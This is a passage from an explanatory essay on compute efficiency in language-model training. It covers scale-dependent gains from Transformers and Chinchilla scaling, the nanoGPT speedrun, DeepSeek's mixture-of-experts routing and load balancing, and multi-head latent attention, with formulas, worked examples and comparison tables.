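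That is weak evidence for a trend, because it rests on two model sizes and training stopped after 50,000 steps, when the full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge. The larger model's results are also inconsistent. Both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should make the gain at least 1. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent improvements also fell, from 3.48x to 1.80x, when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, little of the gain would remain at frontier scale.

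### Dividing compute between parameters and text

The second large scale-dependent gain came from correcting a rule of thumb rather than adding a new component. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most of any extra compute into the model. With ten times the compute, a developer following the rule would make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at about the same rate, a result known by the name of their model, Chinchilla. Later work traced Kaplan's error to small experiments, a parameter count that left out part of the model, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

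Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of the error on paper. They took the Chinchilla equation as the truth,

L(N, D) = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

They then used the number of parameters N and tokens D that Kaplan's rule recommends for a compute budget C to calculate how much compute a developer would need to reach the same loss with the best split between N and D.

At 1e23 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. The best split under the equation is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The larger model is trained on too little text, and a developer using the best split could match it with about a seventh of the compute. The best split reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.4 at 1e22 FLOP and only 1.2 at 1e20. Near 1e19 the two rules do equally well, so someone who tested both with small runs would have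 seen no reason to switch.

The paper then multiplies the gains for a 2023 budget of 1.3e22 FLOP. Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule gives 352x, and the Chinchilla correction gives another 3.7x. Everything else adds 2.6x, mostly from a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts taken from the literature, which brings the total to about 3,360x. Because the gains multiply, it is fair to divide the credit by their logarithms. The first two gains, which depend on scale, then account for 88% of the total.

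So much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions may be a few old ideas paying off more as budgets grew.

### How much weight the reconstruction can bear

The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017. Epoch AI objected that the paper's first version drew conclusions about 1e23 FLOP from runs of at most 1e18 FLOP, and under 1e17 for the LSTMs. It called this heroic extrapolation and pointed out that scale dependence might change with scale. The main reconstruction in the current version stops at 1.3e22 FLOP, still about five orders of magnitude beyond those LSTM runs.

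Over that distance, a small error in slope produces a very large error in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% either way, while holding the curves to the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17x to 2,160,000x. The two scale-dependent shifts still made up most of the total in every case, so the finding that they dominate is better supported than the 3,360x figure.

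The LSTM may also have been poorly tuned. One LSTM's loss improved from 6.5 with the dropout settings that the older literature recommends to 5.9 without dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training. Other settings might matter as much. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, and the authors concede that better tuning could narrow the gap. The Chinchilla factor is uncertain for a different reason. It assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

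The experiments also leave out training data and post-training. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for a large part of measured progress. It notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with methods whose gains depend on scale. But better data could also steepen the scaling curve, so the two explanations overlap.

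The research organisation Forethought raised nearly the opposite objection in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. It argues that the paper may understate scale dependence, because the paper treats the gain from mixture-of-experts as constant when later studies found that it grows with compute. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the main method behind reasoning models, probably also depends on scale. A model has to solve some of the problems before training can reinforce its successes, and a very small model may solve almost none. Forethought admits that no experiment has settled this.

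It also estimates how fast methods would have improved if compute had stayed fixed. Using the first version's numbers, the gain is 21,400x along the historical path of rising compute budgets and 155x at a constant 1e18 FLOP. Holding compute fixed lengthens the doubling time of efficiency from about 7 months to about 13, and most of the 155x still comes from the Transformer. These figures are out of date, but the same reasoning applies to the revised ones.

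### The nanoGPT speedrun

Ablating improvements one at a time can give a misleading picture of their combined gain, and few researchers have the resources to test every combination. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, avoids this problem because each entrant starts from the current best recipe and has to improve on it. Entrants train a small GPT-2-style model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The competition started from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

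The training run took 45 minutes in May 2024. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that in June an automated research system from the company Recursive reached 77.5 seconds, compared with 79.7 for the best human-built version. The 77.5-second run is about 35 times faster than the one in May 2024.

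On average, each new record in the NanoGPT speedrun cut the training time by less than 5%. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes from 2025, with rough estimates that each saved between half a second and four seconds. The changes include starting training passages at the beginning of documents and letting the model look back over more text as training proceeds.

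METR sorted the records by where the main idea came from. Ideas that contributors imported directly from papers or software libraries gave 6.7x, ideas they adapted from earlier work gave 3.0x, and ideas they invented gave 1.6x. The early records mostly came from catching up with what the best labs already did. Only one of the first twenty was an invention, the Muon optimizer, which the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used in models thousands of times larger. A third of the later records were inventions. The categories are a matter of judgement, and METR used an AI assistant to assign them.

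The competition measures time, but a compute gap concerns FLOP, so Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used AI tools to estimate the FLOP used in each record. Nearly all of the speed-up came from doing fewer operations, and better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1x. Changes to the network's architecture were the largest category. The 1.1x figure may understate what better chip use can contribute elsewhere, because Karpathy's starting code was already highly optimised. Engineering changes such as faster attention software made up a much larger share of the savings in the 2025 list, about 9 of the 28 seconds.

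Gundlach estimates that the 31x improvement works out to about 1.6x a year. He spreads it over seven years because the starting recipe was essentially a GPT-2 from 2019, and contributors spent much of their time adding improvements that others had found since then. Counting only the 22 months of the competition would give 6.5x a year. His estimate excludes gains from better data, since the competition fixes the dataset.

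There is some evidence that these gains carry over to larger models. Training curves in the competition's repository show similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, slightly larger for the small model. Karpathy also moved many of the improvements into nanochat, a separate project that trains models to GPT-2's level on 22 benchmark tests. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that the cost of training a model to that level had fallen from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73, though cheaper hardware accounts for part of that. But the competition's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks probably won't scale. After 77 records on the same task, some of the settings presumably suit only a 124-million-parameter model. Even 1.5 billion parameters is only about 4% of the 37 billion that DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token.

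### What a lab with little compute can gain

The largest gains in these experiments cannot explain a compute gap between two models of the same year. Suppose a rival model trained with 2e24 FLOP matches a reference model trained with 1e25. Both labs train Transformers and know about Chinchilla, so each recipe is hundreds or thousands of times as efficient as an LSTM would be, and this shared advantage cancels almost completely. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at 2x.

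This also weakens the yearly trends as a defence. If part of a measured 3x a year came from running old methods with more and more compute, a follower that uses less compute than its predecessor can't claim that part. Its expected gain after six or twelve months would be smaller than the trend implies.

Newer and smaller improvements can still explain a difference between two labs if only one has them. A lab would need about seven improvements worth 1.3x each to close a fivefold gap if they multiplied cleanly. It would need nine or ten if their combined gain shrank as much as the one that fell from 21.7x to 7.9x, and 27 at the worst measured rate, where 3.55x shrank to 1.33x. It is easy to believe that a lab has seven modest advantages over a careless competitor, but not that it has 27 over a good one.

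The speedrun gives a rough idea of how such a total splits between public and private knowledge. The 6.7x came from methods that any competent lab could have taken from papers and libraries. The 1.6x from inventions is closer to what a rival would have to find by itself, and the 3.0x from adapted ideas falls in between. These numbers come from a tiny model and can't be applied directly to a frontier run, but they suggest that adopting published methods can save more compute than original research.

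A lab with few chips is at a disadvantage in finding scale-dependent methods, because they may seem worthless in the small experiments it can run. Using methods that others have already published is much easier. A training run of 2e24 FLOP is small by frontier standards, but it is more than a million times larger than any of the runs in which Gundlach and colleagues saw the Transformer pull ahead, so a lab training at that scale gets most of the benefit of these methods.

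The cancellation fails when only one of the two labs uses a scale-dependent method. For example, Sanderson and colleagues calculated DeepSeek-V3's elevenfold gain by comparing it with Llama 3.1-405B, but only DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model.

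## Fine-grained mixture-of-experts

Llama 3.1-405B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion, so it needs about an eleventh as much computation per training token. The overall efficiency gain may be less than elevenfold, because a model might perform worse when it doesn't use most of its parameters for each token. Researchers have measured how much of the gain remains by comparing mixture-of-experts models with dense ones.

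### How the router picks experts

In each layer of a Transformer, attention comes first, then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters and do most of the computation. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses a few of them for each token.

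When a token reaches the router, it is a list of numbers, the vector u. Each expert i has a vector of its own, e_i, which training adjusts like any other parameter. DeepSeek (2024) describes the following steps in its technical report on V3:

1. The router multiplies u and e_i number by number and adds up the products. A function called the sigmoid turns the sum into a score s_i between 0 and 1.
2. The router selects the K experts with the highest scores. The others do no computation for this token.
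3. It divides each selected score by the sum of the selected scores, which gives weights g_i that add up to 1.
4. Each selected expert processes u, and the layer adds their outputs together, weighted by g_i.

Suppose there are four experts with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and K is 2. The router selects the first two and gives them weights of 0.8/1.4 = 0.57 and 0.6/1.4 = 0.43. The experts start with random parameters, and training determines which tokens each one processes, without anyone assigning them subjects.

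The computation per token depends on K and the size of each expert, but barely on the number of experts. A developer can therefore add experts to give the model room for more knowledge while using almost no extra FLOP. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, compared several designs by training small models on 100 billion tokens. A dense model with 0.2 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.060. A Switch Transformer, an earlier mixture-of-experts design, reached 1.881 with ten times as many parameters but the same computation per token.

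### Many small experts and a shared one

Earlier designs often had only 8 or 16 experts in a layer and sent each token to one or two of them. Dai and colleagues at DeepSeek saw two problems with this. Each expert had to handle many unrelated kinds of text, and several experts learned the same common knowledge.

Dai and colleagues addressed the first problem by splitting each expert into m smaller ones and selecting m times as many. The total parameters and the computation per token stay the same, but the router has far more combinations to choose from. A router that selects two of four experts has 6 possible combinations. If each expert is split in half, the router selects four of eight and has 70. In their example, splitting 16 experts into 64 raises the number of combinations from 120 to about 4.4 billion.

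To deal with the duplicated knowledge, they set aside shared experts that process every token. The router chooses only among the rest, called routed experts. The output of the whole layer is then

output = u + Σ FFN_shared(u) + Σ g_i · FFN_i(u)

where FFN stands for the feed-forward network inside an expert, the first sum covers the shared experts, and the second covers the routed experts that the router selected. Each mixture-of-experts layer in DeepSeek-V3 has 1 shared expert and 256 routed experts, of which it selects 8 per token. There are about 410 trillion ways to choose 8 from 256, although a limit on how many servers a token may visit rules some of them out.

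In the small experiments, the DeepSeek design with both changes reached a loss of 1.808. GShard, an older Google mixture-of-experts design that selects 2 of 16 large experts, reached 1.867 with the same number of total and active parameters. GShard matched the DeepSeek design only with experts 1.5 times as large, which raised its computation per token by about 35%. The two changes therefore gave an efficiency gain of about 1.35x over GShard, much less than the design's gain over a dense model.

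The evidence that shared experts help is weaker than one of the paper's results suggests. When Dai and colleagues disabled the shared expert in a trained model and used one more routed expert instead, the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414. But this only shows that the trained model depended on its shared expert, and a model trained without one would have learned to compensate. Changing the number of shared experts made almost no difference, with losses of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811 for one, two and four.

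### Balancing the load with a bias

Without correction, a router may keep sending tokens to the same few experts, leaving the others with too little training to become useful. The uneven load also wastes time, because developers place experts on different GPUs, and the GPUs with rarely used experts have to wait for the busy ones.

The usual remedy was to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. For V3, DeepSeek relied mainly on a bias b_i for each expert. The router ranks the experts by s_i + b_i but calculates the weights g_i from s_i alone. After each training step, the training software lowers b_i by a small fixed amount if expert i received too many tokens and raises it by the same amount if the expert received too few.

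In the earlier example, suppose the first expert is overloaded and has a bias of −0.4, while the third has a bias of +0.2. The ranking scores become 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, so the router selects the second and third experts. Their weights are still calculated from the original scores of 0.6 and 0.3, which gives 0.67 and 0.33, so the bias moves the token to a less busy expert without inflating that expert's weight.

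DeepSeek kept a very small penalty against extreme imbalance within a single passage. It reports that the bias method gave better models than penalties alone, and that V3 never had to drop a token because an expert was full. Other developers have since adopted the method. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) uses a modified version in experiments at Amazon.

### Measured savings over dense models

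DeepSeek's own comparisons from January 2024 are dated but unusually clean, because both models were trained on the same text. DeepSeekMoE 16B has 16.4 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active. Dai and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek 7B, a dense model, after training both on 2 trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model predicted text slightly better and did about as well overall on benchmarks, using 40.5% of the computation. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.5x.

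In a preliminary comparison at a larger size, a mixture-of-experts model with 145 billion parameters matched the dense DeepSeek 67B with 28.5% of the computation, a gain of 3.5x. A version that used half as many experts needed only 18.2%, a gain of 5.5x. But all three models were trained on just 245 billion tokens, which is very little for a dense model with 67 billion parameters. By the Chinchilla equation in the previous section, a dense model with about 11 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens, would reach the same loss as the 67B model with half the compute. The mixture-of-experts models also had too little text, so it's unclear whether a fairer comparison would raise or lower the gain.

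Much larger savings appear in the work of Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, a mostly Polish group that studied smaller experts at about the same time as DeepSeek. They ran over 100 experiments and fitted the equation

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

As before, N is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The new variable G is granularity, the width of an ordinary feed-forward network divided by the width of one expert. Raising G shrinks the second term, so smaller experts reduce the loss, but each further increase in G reduces it by less.

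With a budget of 1.9e20 FLOP, the best design under this equation has about a billion active parameters, trains on 29 billion tokens and reaches a loss of 2.49. The equation the group fitted to dense models implies that the best dense model with the same loss would need about 3.7 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens and 3.6e21 FLOP, about 19 times as much compute. Krajewski and colleagues themselves give a gain of 20x at 1e20 FLOP and over 40x beyond 1e25 FLOP.

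The 40x figure deserves little weight because it is for a training run five orders of magnitude larger in compute than the experiments support. The largest model tested had 3.7 billion parameters, of which only about 85 million were active, and the longest training runs used 130 billion tokens. Even training that model on that many tokens would have taken less than 1e20 FLOP, which puts the 20x figure at the edge of the data.

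The most useful measurement for judging DeepSeek-V3 comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group. The team trained over 300 models to measure "efficiency leverage", their name for the compute-equivalent gain over a dense model. They found that the gain rises as the share of active experts falls and as training compute grows.

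Tian and colleagues then tested a prediction from these runs at a larger scale. They trained Ling-mini-beta, a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta uses 0.85 billion parameters per token, selecting 12 of 384 routed experts plus a shared one. The models' final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a large set of benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense model. Because both models trained on the same text, the efficiency gain is roughly the ratio of their active parameters, about 7x.

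The two models' losses differed by 0.01, and the paper is inconsistent about which was lower. If the dense model's was, the Chinchilla equation implies that a dense model about 14% smaller could have matched Ling-mini-beta, which would put the gain nearer to 6x. The same equation suggests that 6.1 billion parameters was close to the best size for the dense model's budget, so it wasn't a weak baseline. However, Ant Group and DeepSeek were each measuring a design they planned to use, so neither result is independent.

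### Why the estimates run from 2x to 40x

The 2x that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature is lower than every direct comparison above. Most of the spread makes sense once the results are in order of how many parameters are active:

| Mixture-of-experts model | Dense reference | Parameters active | Training compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | DeepSeek 7B | 17% | 3.6e22 FLOP | 2.5x |
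| DeepSeekMoE 145B | DeepSeek 67B | 15% | 3.5e22 FLOP | 3.5x |
| The same with half as many experts selected | DeepSeek 67B | 9% | 2.2e22 FLOP | 5.5x |
| Ling-mini-beta | Dense 6.1B | 5% | 5e21 FLOP | 7x |
| Krajewski and colleagues, fitted curves | Fitted curve | 2% | 1e20 FLOP | 20x |

The gain grows as the share of active parameters shrinks. DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters, so Ling-mini-beta is the closest match.

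Tian and colleagues give three reasons why their gains are lower than those of Krajewski and colleagues, so sparsity isn't the whole explanation. They defined granularity differently and so tested smaller experts, their baseline design activated 1 in 32 experts instead of 1 in 64, and they retuned the learning rate and batch size for each compute budget. The last reason matters most for trusting the numbers, because Krajewski and colleagues used the same settings throughout. If those settings suited the dense models less well, their gain would look larger than it was.

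The advantage also depends on the amount of training text. In 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models would lose their advantage at large sizes, but they had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models learn slowly at first and need more text before their advantage appears. At 1e22 FLOP, the formulas that Tian and colleagues fitted give an optimal amount of text about 1.8 times as large for a mixture-of-experts model as for a dense one. Both later groups increased the amount of text with compute and found that the advantage also grows with compute.

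Tian and colleagues combined their results in a single formula,

gain = Â^(a + d·log C + β·log G + γ·(log G)²)

where C is training compute, G is granularity and Â is the share of experts that are active plus about 0.016. The fitted value of d is negative. Since Â is less than 1, a more negative exponent means a larger gain, so the gain grows with compute. The table below applies their coefficients to a model with the best granularity they found, about 12. It uses base-10 logarithms for compute and base-2 for granularity, which reproduce their prediction of just over 7x for a model like Ling-mini-beta.

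| Share of experts active | 1e20 FLOP | 1e22 FLOP | 1e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.6x | 3.6x | 4.8x |
| 6.25% | 3.5x | 5.2x | 7.7x |
| 3.1% | 4.5x | 7.2x | 11.5x |
| 0.8% | 6.3x | 11.2x | 19.6x |

The formula gives a gain of 2.2x at 1e20 FLOP for a coarser model with a granularity of 2 and one in eight experts active. So the 2x that Gundlach and colleagues used is reasonable for an older design on a small compute budget, but too low for a recent design. DeepSeek-V3 activates 9 of its 257 experts, or 3.5%, which would give it a gain of about 7x at 1e22 FLOP and 11x at 1e24. The 11x figure is much less certain, because the formula is based on runs of at most 3e20 FLOP.

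Later work hasn't closed that gap. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) aims to predict the best design for about 1e24 FLOP from experiments of at most 3e20. It doesn't search for the best level of sparsity, but fixes it at 8 active experts out of 288, based on earlier studies and the published configurations of large models. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists five earlier scaling laws, none of which varied total parameters, active parameters, training text and granularity together, so each holds fixed a factor that mattered in the others.

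### Diminishing returns, memory and communication

The gain grows more slowly than the number of experts. In the table, going from 12.5% to 6.25% active at 1e22 FLOP doubles the number of experts and raises the gain by 46%, while going from 3.1% to 0.8% quadruples the number and raises the gain by only 54%. As the number of experts keeps growing, the gain given by the formula levels off at about 14x for that budget.

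Splitting experts more finely also stops helping at some point. Tian and colleagues found that loss fell until granularity reached about 12 and then rose, and that the best granularity was lower when the load was poorly balanced. In Sarkar and colleagues' experiments, loss fell up to a granularity of 4 and was flat or slightly worse at 8. Krajewski and colleagues saw steady improvement over most of their range, but performance declined when the router had more parameters than the experts it selected. The three groups measure granularity against different widths, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

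Parameters that a token doesn't use add nothing to the FLOP count, but they still take up memory. Even at one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, while a dense model with the same computation per token would need 37. During training, the GPUs also have to hold the gradients and the optimizer state.

No single GPU can hold all the experts, so tokens must be sent between GPUs. DeepSeek spread the experts across 64 GPUs in 8 servers. The links between servers were about a third as fast as those inside a server, so DeepSeek sent each token to at most 4 servers. Even so, communication took about as long as computation, and DeepSeek needed special scheduling to do both at once.

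Sarkar and colleagues show how these overheads can change the best design. They trained models with up to 79 billion parameters and found, like Tian and colleagues, that for a fixed number of FLOP the sparsest model always had the lowest predicted loss. At 3.3e21 FLOP, that model had 98.5% of its parameters inactive. They then asked what four servers with Nvidia B200 chips could train in five days. Any model with more than 96% of its parameters inactive left the chips idle for so long that the servers couldn't complete 3.3e21 FLOP in time. The best design for those five days was less sparse, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one's.

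A gain in FLOP efficiency may overstate the saving in GPU-hours. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has a gain of 7x but runs at 25% utilization, while a dense model would reach 40%. The saving in GPU-hours is then 7 × 25/40, or about 4.4x.

### When equal loss hides unequal abilities

Almost all of these gains were measured by comparing models at equal loss, and two models with the same loss can have quite different strengths. DeepSeekMoE 16B beat DeepSeek 7B on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by 64.8 to 59.7, but lost on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, by 45.0 to 48.2. The larger DeepSeekMoE model had the same weakness, scoring 39.4 on MMLU against 45.1 for the dense 67B model.

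Dai and colleagues attribute DeepSeekMoE 16B's weak results on tests like MMLU to its small number of attention parameters, about 0.5 billion compared with 2.5 billion in DeepSeek 7B. A version of DeepSeek 7B with a reduced form of attention also did badly on these tests, which supports their explanation. Adding experts lets a model store more, but it doesn't improve the model's ability to relate one part of a text to another.

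The differences between Ling-mini-beta and the dense model are even larger on other tests. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the dense model scored 48.0 and Ling-mini-beta 35.7. On HumanEval-Plus, a programming test, Ling-mini-beta scored 51.8 and the dense model 35.4. Ling-mini-beta's gain was therefore less than 7x for the skills BBH measures and more than 7x for those HumanEval-Plus measures. Mixture-of-experts models need not be weak on multiple-choice tests, since DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5 on MMLU, comparable to the leading closed models of 2024.

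### If the reference model also uses experts

If the older model also uses experts, the follower loses most of its advantage and gains only from differences in design. The 1.35x gain over GShard is one measurement of such a difference. Greater sparsity would add more. The formula from Tian and colleagues implies that, at 1e22 FLOP, a model with 3.1% of its experts active needs about half the compute of one with 12.5% active. American companies seldom publish the designs of their closed models, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a follower's use of experts explains a factor of 7 or a factor of 2.

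## Latent attention and FP8 training

Using many experts raises capability per FLOP but takes more memory and communication. Latent attention and FP8 training, which also contribute to DeepSeek's reputation for cheap models, mainly save memory and machine time. Latent attention shrinks the data a model keeps in memory while it writes an answer. FP8 training uses numbers with fewer bits, so each chip can do more operations per second. Neither greatly reduces the number of operations in a training run, so they explain DeepSeek's low GPU-hours and the low cost of its answers better than they explain high capability per FLOP.

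### The KV cache

In each layer, attention turns every token into a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. The model compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the tokens' values:

output = Σ softmax(q · k_j / √d) · v_j

The sum runs over all tokens j up to the current one, d is the length of a key, and the softmax function produces the weights. The model does this in many parallel units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads in each of its 61 layers.

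In pre-training, the model processes all the tokens of a passage together. When it generates text, it adds one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. The software stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek's paper on hardware, that the speed of generation then depends mostly on how fast a chip can read its memory, because the chip does little arithmetic for each number it reads.

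In a standard design with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, each attention head would store a 128-number key and a 128-number value for every token. With 128 heads in each of 61 layers, that makes 2 × 128 × 128 × 61, or about 2 million numbers per token, which take up 4 megabytes at two bytes each. A conversation of 128,000 tokens would need 512 gigabytes, several times what one GPU can hold.

Most developers reduce the cache by letting heads share keys and values. In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share one set. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which each group of heads has its own set. Llama 3.1-405B, for example, stores 8 keys and 8 values per layer for each token.

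### Compressing keys and values

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with its V2 model in 2024. Every head still has its own keys and values, but the model doesn't store them. For each token, DeepSeek-V3 does the following in every layer:

1. It multiplies the token's vector h, which has 7,168 numbers, by a matrix to get a latent vector of 512 numbers: c = W_down · h.
2. It multiplies h by another matrix to get 64 numbers, and rotates them by angles that depend on the token's position: r = RoPE(W_pos · h).
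3. It stores c and r in the cache.
4. It can then rebuild the key and value for any head i: k_i = [W_k,i · c ; r] and v_i = W_v,i · c.

The semicolon means the model joins the two vectors end to end, so each key has 128 + 64 = 192 numbers. Training adjusts all these matrices along with the rest of the model, so the model learns what to keep in the 512 numbers. The model also compresses its queries to 1,536 numbers, which saves memory during training but doesn't affect the cache.

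Rebuilding the keys of thousands of earlier tokens at every step would be expensive. The model can avoid this by rearranging the multiplication. If h′ is the current token's vector and W_q produces its query, the part of the score that ignores position is

(W_q · h′) · (W_k · c) = (W_kᵀ · W_q · h′) · c

The software can multiply W_kᵀ and W_q in advance, so the model compares each query directly with the stored c. A similar step merges W_v into the matrix that follows attention.

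This shortcut is why DeepSeek uses a separate positional key. Rotary encoding marks a token's position by rotating its query and key. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) explains that rotating the whole key would put a rotation between W_q and W_k that changes with the distance between the two tokens, which would prevent multiplying the matrices in advance. DeepSeek therefore confines position to the 64 numbers in r, which all heads share.

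The table compares cache sizes at two bytes per number. The first three rows use DeepSeek-V3's dimensions with other kinds of attention, and the last three show real models.

| Attention design | Numbers per token per layer | Layers | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32,768 | 61 | 4.0 MB |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 2,048 | 61 | 250 KB |
| Multi-query | 256 | 61 | 31 KB |
| Latent (DeepSeek-V3) | 576 | 61 | 70 KB |
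| Grouped-query (Qwen2.5-72B) | 2,048 | 80 | 328 KB |
| Grouped-query (Llama 3.1-405B) | 2,048 | 126 | 516 KB |

Latent attention needs about a fifty-seventh of the memory of standard attention, which hardly any large model still uses. Zhao and colleagues compare V3 with Llama 3.1-405B, whose cache is about seven times as large. Half of that difference comes from Llama having twice as many layers. With the same number of layers, the common grouped design needs 3.6 times as much memory as latent attention, and multi-query attention needs less than half as much.

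### Whether latent attention improves the model

If latent attention also made models better, it would raise capability per FLOP. DeepSeek's own ablations for V2 suggest that it does make them better. Epoch AI describes the ablations as showing significant gains over grouped-query and multi-query attention, but says it's unclear how much to trust the results. Epoch AI considers latent attention a possible reason for V3's quality.

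Wang and Kantarcioglu point out that latent attention also beat standard attention in DeepSeek's tests, which is surprising because compression should lose information. A standard key can use all 7,168 numbers in h, whereas a latent key (apart from its positional part) depends on only 512. Wang and Kantarcioglu suspect that the improvement came entirely from the separate positional key. No published ablation tests this, though it would be easy to give standard attention the same positional key and compare. If they are right, the quality gain and the memory saving have different causes, and a lab could have had the first without the second.

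Neither account converts the improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, and all the measurements of it come from the company that designed the method. The cautious assumption is that latent attention performs about as well as standard attention. That would still be useful, because the sharing methods that most developers use save memory but lose some quality.

Latent attention could also raise capability per FLOP by reducing the compute that attention uses in training, but the possible gain is small. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion FLOP per token for passages of 4,096 tokens. The 6 × active parameters rule gives 222 billion, so attention accounts for about 11% of the total. Even if attention took no compute, total training compute would fall by a factor of 1.13.

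### More arithmetic in generation

Latent attention increases the arithmetic done during generation. After the rearrangement, each head compares its query with the 576 stored numbers instead of a 192-number key, and averages 512-number latent vectors instead of 128-number values. This raises the work per earlier token from 320 multiplications per head to 1,088, or 3.4 times as many.

Across 128 heads and 61 layers, that comes to about 17 million FLOP for each earlier token. The 37 billion active parameters take about 74 billion FLOP per new token, so attention needs as much computation as the parameters once the text is about 4,400 tokens long. Epoch AI puts this point at around 5,000 tokens for V3 and 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. It describes V3 as unusual because arithmetic rather than memory limits its speed on long texts.

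For most chips this is a good trade. A GPU generating text with a conventional model spends much of its time waiting for memory, which leaves arithmetic capacity unused. In training, the model can rebuild the full keys and values, since it processes many tokens at once and rebuilding takes little computation by comparison.

### Cheap generation and reinforcement learning

A smaller cache lets each GPU work on more answers at once. The GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce a token, and one read can serve every answer in the batch. Suppose a GPU has 20 gigabytes free for the cache and each answer is 4,000 tokens long. At the sizes in the table, it can hold the caches for about 70 answers with latent attention, 20 with grouped-query attention and 1 with standard attention.

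This affects training as well as serving, because reasoning models learn from answers they generate themselves. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generation a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's first round of reasoning training required generating about 2 trillion tokens, assuming 8,000 updates, each based on 1,024 questions with 64 answers each of about 4,000 tokens. Generating them would cost at most $2.2 million at DeepSeek's original V3 price of $1.10 per million tokens. The number of questions per update is a guess based on DeepSeek's earlier work.

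Epoch AI estimated that this round, including the updates, took 6.1e23 FLOP, slightly under a fifth of the compute for pre-training V3. So a lab with few chips can do such training only if it can generate text efficiently. Latent attention helps even though it adds FLOP, because it saves memory and time, which the lab is short of.

Low prices are weaker evidence of efficiency. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens for R1 when OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin, with DeepSeek selling at close to cost.

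### DeepSeek-V4's compressed attention

Latent attention stores less for each token, but the cache and the arithmetic still grow with every token. If V3's attention covered a million tokens, it would need about 17 trillion FLOP per new token, 230 times as much as the calculations that use the model's parameters. DeepSeek's next design, described in the company's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), also merges neighbouring tokens. The V4 models accept a million tokens and have two kinds of layer, which mostly alternate.

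In the first kind, called compressed sparse attention, the model merges every 4 tokens into one cache entry of 512 numbers, which serves as both key and value. A small network quickly scores all the entries, and the model attends only to the highest-scoring ones. The larger model, V4-Pro, selects 1,024 of the 250,000 entries that a million tokens produce.

The second kind, heavily compressed attention, merges every 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to attend to them all. Both kinds keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most.

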